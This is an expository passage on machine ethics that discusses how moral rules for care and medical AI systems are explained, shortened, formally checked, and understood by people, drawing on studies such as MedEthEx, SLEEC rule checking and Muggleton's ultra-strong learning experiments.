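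Krarup and colleagues suggest that people draw the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. They caution that the test used simple principles and a single dilemma, and that more complicated principles may need an explanation of the principle itself.

### Newer studies

There seems to be no published replication with moral decisions, but newer experiments have tested contrastive explanations on other subjects. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and preferences. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation takes six statements, including one about a colleague who is not in her office. Explaining why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's takes two: it had a card, and it preferred to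 use its own.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision structures and found that the advantage of contrastive explanations over full ones grows with complexity. Once full explanations contained more than ten statements, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length however long the full one became. If long moral rules behave in the same way, a single decision could be explained briefly even when the whole rule could not.

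Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the other two. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones; for the pancake robot, the ratings were 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none.

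In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and so omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had never expected the robot to toss it. He recommends letting users state the alternative they have in mind, as Krarup's conductor does.

People may trust and follow moral advice without weighing the reasons for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice on the bridge dilemma. When ChatGPT advised pushing the man and gave an argument, 70% judged that pushing was right, compared with 27% when it argued against pushing. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The argument made no significant difference, whether the advice came from ChatGPT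 or from an unnamed "moral advisor". The participants were judging a dilemma rather than checking a machine's rule, but the result suggests that giving a reason for a verdict won't by itself make people examine the verdict.

### Choosing which true reason to give

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, someone has to choose which to report. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an applicant rejected for two such reasons. The first is a failed interview and a failed essay, and the second is the failed interview, a low test score and middling grades. Passing the interview would have removed both reasons, but an applicant who heard only the first might write a better essay instead and be surprised by a second rejection.

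The number of sufficient reasons can grow quickly. Under the rule "act if at least three of these five reasons apply", when all five apply, any three are enough for the decision. That gives ten sufficient reasons, and none of the five facts is necessary. Lindner and Möllney's program lists every sufficient reason. For the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from side effects, it took several minutes on a desktop computer to explain even the one-against-one trolley problem.

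The choice also lets designers deceive people with true statements. A hospital's program might challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the patient doesn't understand the illness and faces severe harm, or if the hospital would lose money. Many patients will meet both conditions, and the program can truthfully cite the first. If its designers had it mention money only when the first condition doesn't apply, most families would never hear about that clause.

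Explanations can also be sensible one at a time and contradictory together. Liao and colleagues give a second table of scores, for a robot with a low battery. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, and the scores for warning, notifying and waiting are the same as before. By one clause, charging is preferable to waiting for a task because it does so much more for the robot's readiness. By another, waiting is preferable to charging because it does the patient more good and the loss of readiness is just within the permitted limit. Either would satisfy someone who asked about only one of the two actions, but together they leave the actions tied. The tie is easy to overlook. Liao and colleagues write that the preferences are the same as in the first situation, where waiting was simply better than charging, but by their own numbers they are not. (The robot still warns the patient, since warning beats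 both.)

### Learning the rule by asking questions

A defender of single explanations can reply that people can ask for more than one. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes explanation as a series of questions and answers that continues until the person understands the robot's plan. A person who asked about enough decisions might learn the whole rule in pieces small enough to follow.

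For MedEthEx this works remarkably well. Sufficient reasons for the verdicts on its four training cases are enough to reconstruct the rule:

| Patient refuses | Sufficient reason for the verdict | Cases covered, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| antibiotic | accept: fully autonomous | 9 |
| medicine for symptoms | accept: no harm and no great benefit lost | 4 |
| chemotherapy | challenge: not fully autonomous, some harm | 6 |
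| facial surgery | challenge: not fully autonomous, great benefit lost | 3 |

Four cases appear twice, so the answers cover all 18. A sufficient reason is a small rule that holds for every case with the same facts. It doesn't settle the other cases, so someone who asked only about the antibiotic would not learn how the full rule treats refusals that are less than fully autonomous. The eldercare robot's ten perceptions allow 1,024 combinations. Some are impossible, but a user would probably still need far more than four questions and could not easily tell when to stop asking.

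Asking about a case can also expose a fault that is hard to find by reading the rule. The invented hospital rule near the start wrongly requires staff to leave one kind of patient alone. A sufficient reason for that verdict is that he is not in pain, does not understand his illness and has a family that opposes the refusal. Anyone who heard that reason would see that the rule is flawed. But someone has to ask about this kind of patient, and people are more likely to question a verdict that already looks wrong than one that looks right.

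There is some evidence that people learn from a series of explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. After 14 practice cases, they took a test without help. Those who had seen contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one a layperson would probably make, got 47% right. Those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, and those who had practised without AI got 32%.

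Contrastive explanations helped, but after 14 cases the people who read them were still wrong more than half the time, even though the task involved only exercise intensity, the character's goals and a few preferences. They were also no better at catching the AI's mistakes. The AI gave a poor recommendation in 4 of the 14 practice cases, and participants followed such recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation.

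*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* also distinguishes local questions, about one decision, from global questions, about the model that produces the decisions. A doctor might ask a global question, such as why MedEthEx lets any harm justify a challenge but requires a lost benefit to be great. Explanations of a single verdict don't answer this, because they take the rule as given and work out what follows from it.

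## Why accurate rules grow long, and what shortening them costs

A person who asks about one verdict needs only a small part of a moral rule, but a committee that approves the rule is responsible for all of it. The rule's minimum length depends partly on how many considerations it covers and partly on the language its authors use.

### More duties, more cases

Each duty differential can take nine values, so MedEthEx's three duties allow 729 combinations, and Ross's full list of seven would allow 9⁷ = 4,782,969. A committee reviewing one case per second without breaks would need about twelve minutes for the first set and about eight weeks for the second.

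A short rule can cover many cases. "Never challenge a refusal" covers any number of them, and the eldercare robot's rule handles seven duties in ten clauses. But more cases allow more complicated rules, and most possible rules are complicated. The invented hospital rule near the start uses five yes-or-no facts, which allow 32 combinations. A rule can give either verdict for each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. A clause can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible clauses, and about 144 million ways to choose up to four of them. So at most 3.4% of the possible rules fit into four clauses, as the hospital rule does.

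Nobody picks moral rules at random, so the correct ones could still be short. The count shows only that a short rule depends on luck or structure, and that a rule can be long even when there are few facts to consider.

### Five signs out of ten

Suppose a hospital calls in an ethicist when a case shows at least five of ten equally important warning signs. That rule fits in one short sentence, but disjunctive normal form has no operator for "at least five", so the rule has to list all 252 possible groups of five signs, each as its own clause. No clause can be dropped, because a case might show exactly those five signs, and no clause can be shortened, because four signs are not enough. For "at least ten of twenty", the sentence is just as short, but the list has 184,756 clauses.

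| Form of the rule | Size |
|---|---|
| English | one sentence |
| Flowchart that asks about one sign at a time and keeps count | 30 questions, at most ten for any one case |
| Clauses joined by "or" | 252 clauses with five conditions each |
| List of every combination that leads to a yes | 638 combinations |

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen logical languages by how compactly they can express the same content. Questions about a statement are generally harder for a computer to answer when the language is more compact. A full list of combinations is among the longest forms and among the easiest to reason with. Darwiche and Marquis also distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages designed for computers to reason with. They note that the most powerful of the second kind are not suitable for people to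 interpret, so the shortest formula for a moral rule could well be one that no ethicist can read.

Other rules are short in one form and huge in another. Suppose a patient may go home if, for each of ten checks, either the result is normal or a doctor has waived the check. Written as requirements joined by "and", this rule takes ten lines. Written as clauses joined by "or", it takes one clause for each combination of normal results and waivers, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses with ten conditions each. *MLIC* (2018) describes a program that learns rules in the first form and can produce the second by learning the opposite verdict and negating the result. But the paper warns that its standard form can express any rule only if the rule is allowed to grow, sometimes to an unmanageable length. The rule about warning signs is long in both forms, with 252 clauses in one and 210 in the other.

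The discharge rule also shows that one verdict can be much harder to explain than the other. A nurse can explain why a patient has to stay by naming one abnormal result that no doctor waived, but she has to account for all ten checks to explain why a patient may leave. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) studies when every verdict has a sufficient reason of no more than a fixed number of facts. MedEthEx's rule meets this standard with a limit of two, since full autonomy alone is a sufficient reason for nine of its verdicts and two facts are enough for each of the others. *Interpretable DNFs* also describes a family of "nested" rules that meet such a limit however many clauses they have.

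### Short rules that are hard to foresee together

Rules with "unless" clauses are usually short, but a system may have dozens of them. ALMI, the home-care robot in the study by Feng and colleagues, has 39. Someone could read them all in an hour, but finding conflicts among them is harder. Each conflict that the researchers' tool found in the study's nine systems involved two or three rules, and 39 rules form 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three.

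Four invented rules for a care robot show how this happens:

1. After a fall, the robot keeps a video link to the family open, unless it has called a nurse.
2. If a video link is open, the robot stays in the room with the user, unless it has called a nurse.
3. If the robot is in the room with the user, it keeps its camera off, unless it has called a nurse.
4. If the camera is off, the robot keeps no video link open, unless it has called a nurse.

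Each rule is easy to understand, and none of them alone requires the robot to call a nurse. Together, the four rules require it to call one after every fall, even if the user has merely slipped and wants to be left alone. If the robot doesn't call a nurse after a fall, it must open a video link. If it opens the link, it must stay in the room, and if it stays, it must turn off its camera. But with its camera off, it must not have a video link open, so it can't obey all four rules.

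Troquard and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete, in the general case, to decide whether a set of "unless" rules and the known facts together require a certain action. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this sort of difficulty with a salad bar. Somebody who takes every ingredient they like judges each one separately, like a person reading rules one at a time, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 judgements. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can both be delicious and still taste horrible together. Finding the best salad by checking every combination of 30 ingredients means comparing more than a billion salads, which takes 34 years at one per second, and each extra ingredient doubles the time.

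A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For the robot, the proof is one situation in which it obeys all the rules without performing the action. A "yes" answer means no such situation exists, and there may be no quick way to show that. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

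The result holds even if every condition and response is a single fact or the negation of one. Troquard and colleagues show this by translating a well-known hard problem, made up of many statements of the form "p or q or r", into SLEEC rules of the form "if not p, then r, unless q". The problem becomes easy for a computer if every condition is the negation of a fact and every response is a fact, but they call such restrictions drastic.

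This result is about the worst case, and Feng and colleagues' tool checked each of its nine real rule sets in under a minute. If no rule's response is another rule's condition, a robot that already knows all the facts may also have an easy job, because it only has to look up which conditions are true. The people who approve the rules have a harder task, because they must foresee what the rules will require in situations that have not happened yet.

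### Shortening a rule without changing its verdicts

Some of a rule's length may be unnecessary. Liao and colleagues print the eldercare robot's rule as a table of 70 lower bounds, but 14 of these are –4 and exclude nothing, so deleting them leaves 56. A whole clause could also be deleted if every case that met it also met another clause. Comparing the ten clauses in pairs turns up none like this, so this rule doesn't get much shorter.

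Clauses that share a condition can be easier to merge. MedEthEx's rule for challenging a refusal has four conditions when written as two clauses, one about harm and one about a great benefit. Both clauses include "not fully autonomous", so stating it once reduces the total to three. However, the shorter version needs a bracket around the harm and benefit conditions, and that grouping is easy to lose in English.

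Deleting a redundant rule also saves space, but it can make a rule set harder to use. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. A second rule requires it to give a signal when it receives such a request, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule is redundant because the other two together set a stricter time limit. Without it, though, a carer has to combine two rules to find out how long a user might wait. Feng and colleagues point out that the first rule would no longer be redundant if the limit in the third were 40 minutes. If an engineer had already deleted the first rule, changing the third in this way would remove the 30-minute guarantee, and nothing in the rule being edited would mention that guarantee.

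Giving a complicated condition a name can save much more. Troquard and colleagues describe a queue in a public office where everyone takes a number. The system calls the person whose number comes up, unless all of the following are true:

- somebody with a later number has a disability;
- the person whose turn it is has offered to give way to people with that disability;
- the person with the later number has agreed to accept such offers.

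In that case the system calls the person with the later number and thanks the one who gave way. Troquard and colleagues replace the whole condition with one predicate, can_priority_swap. Under the new rule, the system calls the person whose turn it is, unless that person can swap with somebody, in which case it calls the other person and thanks the first. In their example, Ana has number 3, Bob has 4, and Luc, who is blind, has 5. Ana has offered to give way to blind people and Luc accepts, so at turn 3 the system calls Luc and thanks Ana.

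The complexity has moved into the definition, where readers are less likely to look. If two people qualify to go before Ana, the English rule doesn't determine which of them goes first, but the program takes the first match in its data. The name "swap" is also misleading, because it suggests that Ana gets Luc's place, but the rule only requires the system to thank her. Luc still holds number 5 when it comes up, so nobody ever calls Ana unless another part of the system exchanges their numbers.

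The term "fully autonomous" shortens MedEthEx's rule in the same way. A patient may fall short of full autonomy because they don't understand the illness, don't understand the consequences of refusing treatment, or are affected by outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fear. Anderson and colleagues also include a lack of money and values that will probably change. That makes at least eight reasons, so without the term, the rule's two clauses for challenging a refusal would become at least sixteen.

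Under one of the sixteen, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient can't afford treatment and faces some harm. A committee would probably notice that trying to change this patient's mind won't help him pay. The short version contains the same instruction, but a reader has to work out what "fully autonomous" means to find it.

### Shortening a rule by giving up some verdicts

A committee could also accept a few wrong verdicts in exchange for a simpler rule. The usual measure of this loss is fidelity, the share of cases in which the simplified rule gives the same verdict as the system's own rule. MedEthEx has only 18 cases, so the committee could calculate fidelity by hand.

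| Simplified rule | Cases that agree | Fidelity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenge a refusal. | 11 | 61% | accepts all seven refusals that the worker should challenge |
| Challenge every refusal that is not fully autonomous. | 16 | 89% | challenges two refusals with little or nothing at stake |
| Challenge every refusal that is not fully autonomous if treatment could prevent harm. | 17 | 94% | accepts one refusal that would cost the patient a great benefit |

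The third rule has the highest fidelity, and its only error is in the case of the man who refuses surgery for the growth on his face. Under this rule the doctor accepts his refusal, and he goes on living as an outcast because of a depression that nobody tried to talk to him about. One of the second rule's two errors is in the case of the patient who has heard false rumours about a medicine for his symptoms. The doctor tries to change his mind when there is little reason to, which takes a few minutes and may annoy him. I would choose the second rule, and I doubt many doctors would disagree, but the third has higher fidelity because fidelity depends only on the number of errors, not on how bad they are.

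Serious errors can be given more weight, but someone has to choose the weight. If leaving the man with the growth alone counts as three ordinary errors, the second rule wins, with two errors to the first rule's three, but if it counts as only one and a half, the result is reversed. Choosing the weight means judging how much a patient's quality of life matters compared with being left in peace, which is what the original rule was supposed to settle.

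Fidelity also depends on how often each case occurs. The table counts all 18 cases equally, but hospitals see some more often than others. In a facial surgery clinic, 40% of refusals might resemble that man's, and the third rule would then agree with the system at most 60% of the time.

A disagreement with the original rule doesn't always count against the simplified one. GenEth's driving principle produces a tie when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. A simpler principle that put the child's safety first would be less faithful to the original in that case, but it would give a better answer.

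### Learning programs that penalise length

Some learning programs trade length against accuracy automatically. They score each candidate rule by combining its errors with a penalty for its length, and choose the rule with the lowest score. The next table shows this scoring for MedEthEx's 18 cases, with one point for each error and three different values for the penalty per condition. The full rule has four conditions because it is written as two clauses.

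| Rule for challenging a refusal | Conditions | Errors | Penalty 0.4 | Penalty 0.6 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 4 | 0 | **1.6** | 2.4 | 8 |
| Not fully autonomous and some harm | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | **2.2** | 5 |
| Not fully autonomous | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | **4** |
| Never | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the penalty from 0.4 to 0.6 changes which rule wins, and under the new rule the doctor no longer tries to help the man with the growth. An engineer who adjusts the penalty may think of it as a technical setting and never learn that the adjustment changed what the doctor does.

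Programs of this kind differ in what they produce. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) deals with decision sets, unordered collections of if-then rules. Each clause must match at least one example with the right verdict, match none with the wrong one, and contain no unnecessary conditions. The paper recommends learning separate clauses for each verdict, which takes more work but makes the result easier to interpret. For MedEthEx, this would mean stating when to accept a refusal as well as when to challenge it. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) arranges such clauses as a small network in which a layer of "and" nodes leads to a single "or" node, so that each "and" node is a readable condition.

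A sparse rule list checks its conditions in a fixed order and gives the verdict attached to the first one that holds. The algorithms that learn these lists typically add a penalty for each line to keep the list short. The fixed order can save a lot of repetition, because each line applies only if the earlier conditions failed and doesn't have to restate that. For the same reason, a reader can't interpret the sixth line without the first five.

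When there are few examples, a penalty on length can remove a condition that matters. The customer-service rule forbids slogans that are both sensitive and irrelevant, but either condition alone would have fitted its five examples. A program that penalised length could therefore have learned to forbid every sensitive slogan, including relevant ones.

Researchers disagree about whether requiring short rules must reduce accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains how requiring a readable form can make a good rule harder to find even when one exists. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast program can always find a three-clause rule that fits all the data, even when such a rule exists. The task becomes feasible if the program may give its answer in another form. Any three-clause rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements joined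 by "and", each of the form "a or b or c", with one condition from each clause. With 20 yes-or-no facts, each of the three places can hold any fact or its negation, which gives 40³ = 64,000 possible requirements. A program can start with all of them and delete each one that a positive example violates. The remaining list gives accurate verdicts, but it may contain thousands of requirements.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of black-box models, argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consists of meaningful facts. Her claim is about data that people meet in practice, while the difficulty of finding three clauses is a worst case, so both can be true. Neither result transfers easily to machine ethics. MedEthEx's exact rule fits in one sentence, so a short rule loses no accuracy in its domain, but that domain has only 18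 cases. GenEth learned its driving principle from six cases, too few to measure how much accuracy a shorter principle would lose.

### Checking a rule that nobody can read

A computer can check a rule that is too long for people to understand. Someone writes a short requirement that the rule should meet, and a solver searches for a case where the rule violates it. If no such case exists, the rule always meets the requirement.

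The eldercare robot's rule is small enough to check in this way by hand. A reasonable requirement is that an action never counts as preferable if it is worse than the alternative on some duty and better on none. Nine of the ten clauses meet this requirement because they require the preferable action to be better on at least one duty. The remaining clause doesn't, and it allows the action to be one point worse on readiness for work. If two actions differ only by that point, each counts as preferable to the other, so they tie. This is the only way the rule fails the requirement, and the failure is minor.

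A second requirement is that an action should not count as preferable if it does the patient much more harm and has only a modest advantage on something else. The rule fails this one badly. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is

- at least 2 points better at preventing persistent immobility,
- at most 1 point worse at honouring commitments, and
- at most 2 points worse at doing the patient good.

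The clause puts no limit on harm. Suppose one action is 2 points better than another on immobility but 4 points worse on harm, the largest difference the scale allows, and the two are otherwise equal. Under this clause the more harmful action is preferable, and no clause favours the other. This might happen if a patient is lying still because of a broken hip and the robot tries to get him moving. The robot's scores may never produce such a pair of actions, and a solver could check that too if it had the decision tree that assigns the scores.

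Both checks depended on someone thinking of the right requirement. Liao and colleagues print the immobility clause in full and explain that it accepts any difference on the duties it doesn't limit, but they don't mention that harm to the patient is one of those duties. A committee could keep adding requirements until they settled every verdict, but it would then have written the whole rule again.

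Feng and colleagues' tool automates such checks for SLEEC rules. It combines the rules with a description of some unwanted behaviour and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies both. It displays the sequence if it finds one, and otherwise produces a proof that the rules prevent the behaviour. The tool can also prove that every rule can be followed in at least one situation. All nine rule sets passed that test, probably because people had already reviewed them by hand. However, the tool misses some kinds of conflict that arise only in particular situations, so finding none does not guarantee that there are none.

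The results of these checks also have to be readable. An early version of the tool listed every fact the system measured whenever it reported a conflict. In a small test, it listed 15 facts for one system and 21 for another, but people used only three of the 15 and one of the 21. *LEGOS-SLEEC* describes a later version that shows only the facts mentioned in the conflicting rules, which came to three for each system. When the rules fail to prevent something, the new version also lists the rules that involve the same events. This helped when the list had three rules, but with nine it was not much better than going through the whole rule set.

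Kleijwegt and colleagues tested whether a language model could help people repair rules by explaining a checker's output. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules with deliberate inconsistencies. With the model's explanations and suggestions, both groups repaired all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without the model, each group repaired only two of four in a different rule set. Both groups worked with the model first, so practice can't explain why they did better with it, but they may have been tired by the second task. Participants said the explanations helped and made them more confident, but some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors. The checker could confirm that the repaired rules were consistent, but the experts had to judge whether they were still the rules they wanted.

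## How complex a rule people can follow

People who approve or repair a moral rule have to understand it first, and several research groups have tested how well people understand logical rules. Few of these rules were about ethics. Most were about subjects such as family trees, games and loans, but many had the same logical form as the rules in MedEthEx.

Several of the experiments use a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. He called a learning program "strong" if it writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols, and "ultra-strong" if people who read the result then do better at the task than people who study the same data on their own. MedEthEx and GenEth are strong learners, but their developers did not test whether they are ultra-strong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that Michie's higher standard makes explanation measurable.

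### Four tests of understanding

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They compare this to a school reading test. Other researchers leave the rule in view or ask different kinds of question. For MedEthEx's rule, the main kinds would look like this:

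| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the verdict | A patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. He faces no harm and would lose a small benefit. What should the worker do? | Accept the refusal. |
| Check a verdict | The program tells the worker to challenge this refusal. Does that follow from the rule? | No. |
| Say what would change it | Would the verdict be different if the patient faced some harm? | Yes. |
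| State the rule | When should the worker challenge a refusal? | When it is not fully autonomous and there is some harm or a great benefit at stake. |

People can predict a rule's results without being able to describe the rule correctly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people graphs with highlighting on the part that a simulated AI had used to classify each one. After 20 practice trials, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more graphs. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A nurse could likewise predict a moral rule's verdicts on familiar cases while misunderstanding what the rule requires.

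Confidence is a weaker measure of understanding. In the same study, people's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was completely correct, and those who saw partly wrong highlighting could not reliably judge how well they were doing.

Reading time is also hard to interpret, because a slow reader may be struggling or just being careful. In one of Muggleton's experiments, students who took less time tended to score higher. *Choosing Complexity* (2026), in which people carry out written rules of graded difficulty, cites an earlier experiment by Oprea with the same tasks, where people spent longer on the tasks they failed than on those they got right.

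### Length and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to choose meals and medicines for imaginary aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. Under a typical line in their rules, the alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. The rules had up to ten such lines and stayed on the screen while people answered.

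The researchers varied how long the rules were, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several lines, either written out each time or defined once under a name. The table gives the estimated extra time per question as a range covering the two settings, meals and medicines.

| Addition to the rule | Extra seconds |
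|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more food or drug type in each line | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rule defined a new concept under a name than when it spelled out the conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make a rule harder to scan.

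None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people coped with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, time pressure greatly reduced accuracy. Unlike a committee, a carer who has to predict what a robot will do in the next few seconds can't take as long as they need.

The results also come from a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, because nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Many were probably rushing to get paid, as the researchers suspect, but some may have found the rules too hard.

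MedEthEx's rule is short partly because the term "fully autonomous" replaces at least eight reasons why a decision may fall short. Lage's results suggest that such a term slows readers down. However, Lage's participants kept meeting new concepts that they would use only briefly, whereas a healthcare worker would learn "fully autonomous" once and use it for years.

Muggleton and colleagues tested a concept that everyone already has. They gave 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog, rules for four family relations and seven questions about each. Some rules used the words "father" and "mother", and others used meaningless labels. Some rules also included an extra concept that meant "parent" but wasn't labelled that way. The averages below combine the paper's scores for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not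 at all.

| Relation | Clauses without the extra concept | Clauses with it | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |

The relation with the longest rule had the highest average. Students always worked through the relations in this order, so practice may have helped, but it can't explain why they did worst on the last one. "Ancestor" is difficult because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. A reader has to apply the same rule again for each generation. The four invented rules that force a care robot to call a nurse are each simple, but together they are hard for a similar reason, because the reader has to follow a chain from one to the next.

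The extra concept made little difference. Its benefit came close to significance only for great-grandparents, when the labels were meaningless and students had not yet had to name the relation (p = 0.09). Familiar names helped. Students who correctly identified the "ancestor" relation averaged 5.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 for those who misidentified it. The paper notes that the causation could run in either direction, because a student who can answer the questions is also more likely to see what the rule means.

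A familiar name lets readers rely on what they already know instead of working through the definition. That saves effort if the name is accurate, but it can also hide a mistake, and the paper seems to contain one. As printed, the "grandfather" rule with the extra concept defines a parent of somebody's father, which includes one grandmother and leaves out the mother's father. If students saw this version, this may partly explain why only 28 of the 78 named the relation correctly. A moral rule with a clause labelled "harm" or "fully autonomous" could contain the same kind of mistake.

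A rule's logical structure also affects how hard it is to learn. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that people were much less accurate at learning rules with "all" or "some" than rules built only from "and", "or" and "not". Participants had to work out the rules from examples, which is harder than reading them, but a moral rule about what every patient or some ethicist must do may be similarly hard to understand.

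### Tables, lists and paragraphs

The same rule can be easier to use in another layout. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared several formats. According to Muggleton and colleagues' summary, people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and also preferred them. A decision table gives the verdict for each combination of conditions. For refusals that are not fully autonomous, MedEthEx's would be:

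| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | accept | accept | challenge |
| Some harm | challenge | challenge | challenge |
| Severe harm | challenge | challenge | challenge |

A table would also help with the invented hospital rule near the start. If it put the patient who understands his illness next to the otherwise identical patient who doesn't, a reader could see that the staff ask the wrong one again. But the table would need 32 cells, and each further yes-or-no fact would double that number.

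Huysmans and colleagues also found that participants made more mistakes, answered more slowly and were less confident with larger models, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018). This suggested that models have limited practical use beyond a certain level of complexity. The relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and it is unclear whether participants knew anything about the subject.

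In an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016; also described by Muggleton and colleagues), people understood rules better when each line applied by itself than when a line applied only if all the earlier ones had not. With the separate rules, people answered questions faster and more accurately, and their written descriptions of what the rules picked out were three times as accurate. SLEEC rules may therefore be easier to follow as separate statements than in their shorter, nested form, though nobody seems to have tested this.

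A rule may be better written as a list of separate lines than as an ordinary paragraph, because people in Lage and colleagues' pilot studies seemed to find the list easier to follow.

Preferring a rule format is different from understanding it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting rules about loans and online fraud. In every format, people correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions about how a given condition affected the prediction. The questions were probably too easy to show which format people understood best, since each covered only one condition. Finance and risk professionals chose what the paper calls a directional rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose points-based formats in 72%.

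### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

The best evidence that people can learn from machine-learned rules comes from Muggleton and colleagues' second experiment. They gave 43 students an invented chemistry problem with the same structure as the grandparent rule. Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded, and the other 21 averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 7. Those 21 then read four clauses that an inductive logic programming system had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students, who read the clauses without first trying to find the rule, averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2.

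This supports Dyoub and colleagues' view that people can understand learned logic programs, at least when the program has four short clauses and the readers have studied Prolog. When Muggleton and colleagues published these results, they were already running another experiment with people who had no background in logic or programming.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. Their Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A player has a "pair" when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is free.

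The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were middling. Half trained on sample positions with only the correct answers, and the other half also saw explanations based on a strategy a program had learned.

| Position | Learned strategy | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move. | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. | Better play (p = 0.028) |
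| Win in three moves | Move so that you have one pair, and so that you can still win in two moves after your opponent blocks it. | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. If a rule has more clauses than people can take in, they learn only part of it and do worse than if they had taught themselves. A rule also won't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it, as when a player can win in one move.

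They measure the first limit by the number of possible rules a learner would have to search through. For a rule of *n* clauses, this is *mⁿ* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*), where *m* is the number of patterns a clause can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each clause can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The full strategy for winning in three moves has seven clauses. When participants described it in their own words, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses, and a group of students rarely covered more than four.

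These limits are rough. The researchers estimated them from participants in the same experiment they were trying to explain. Those participants included just 13 students, whose own results showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had also shown no consistent effect.

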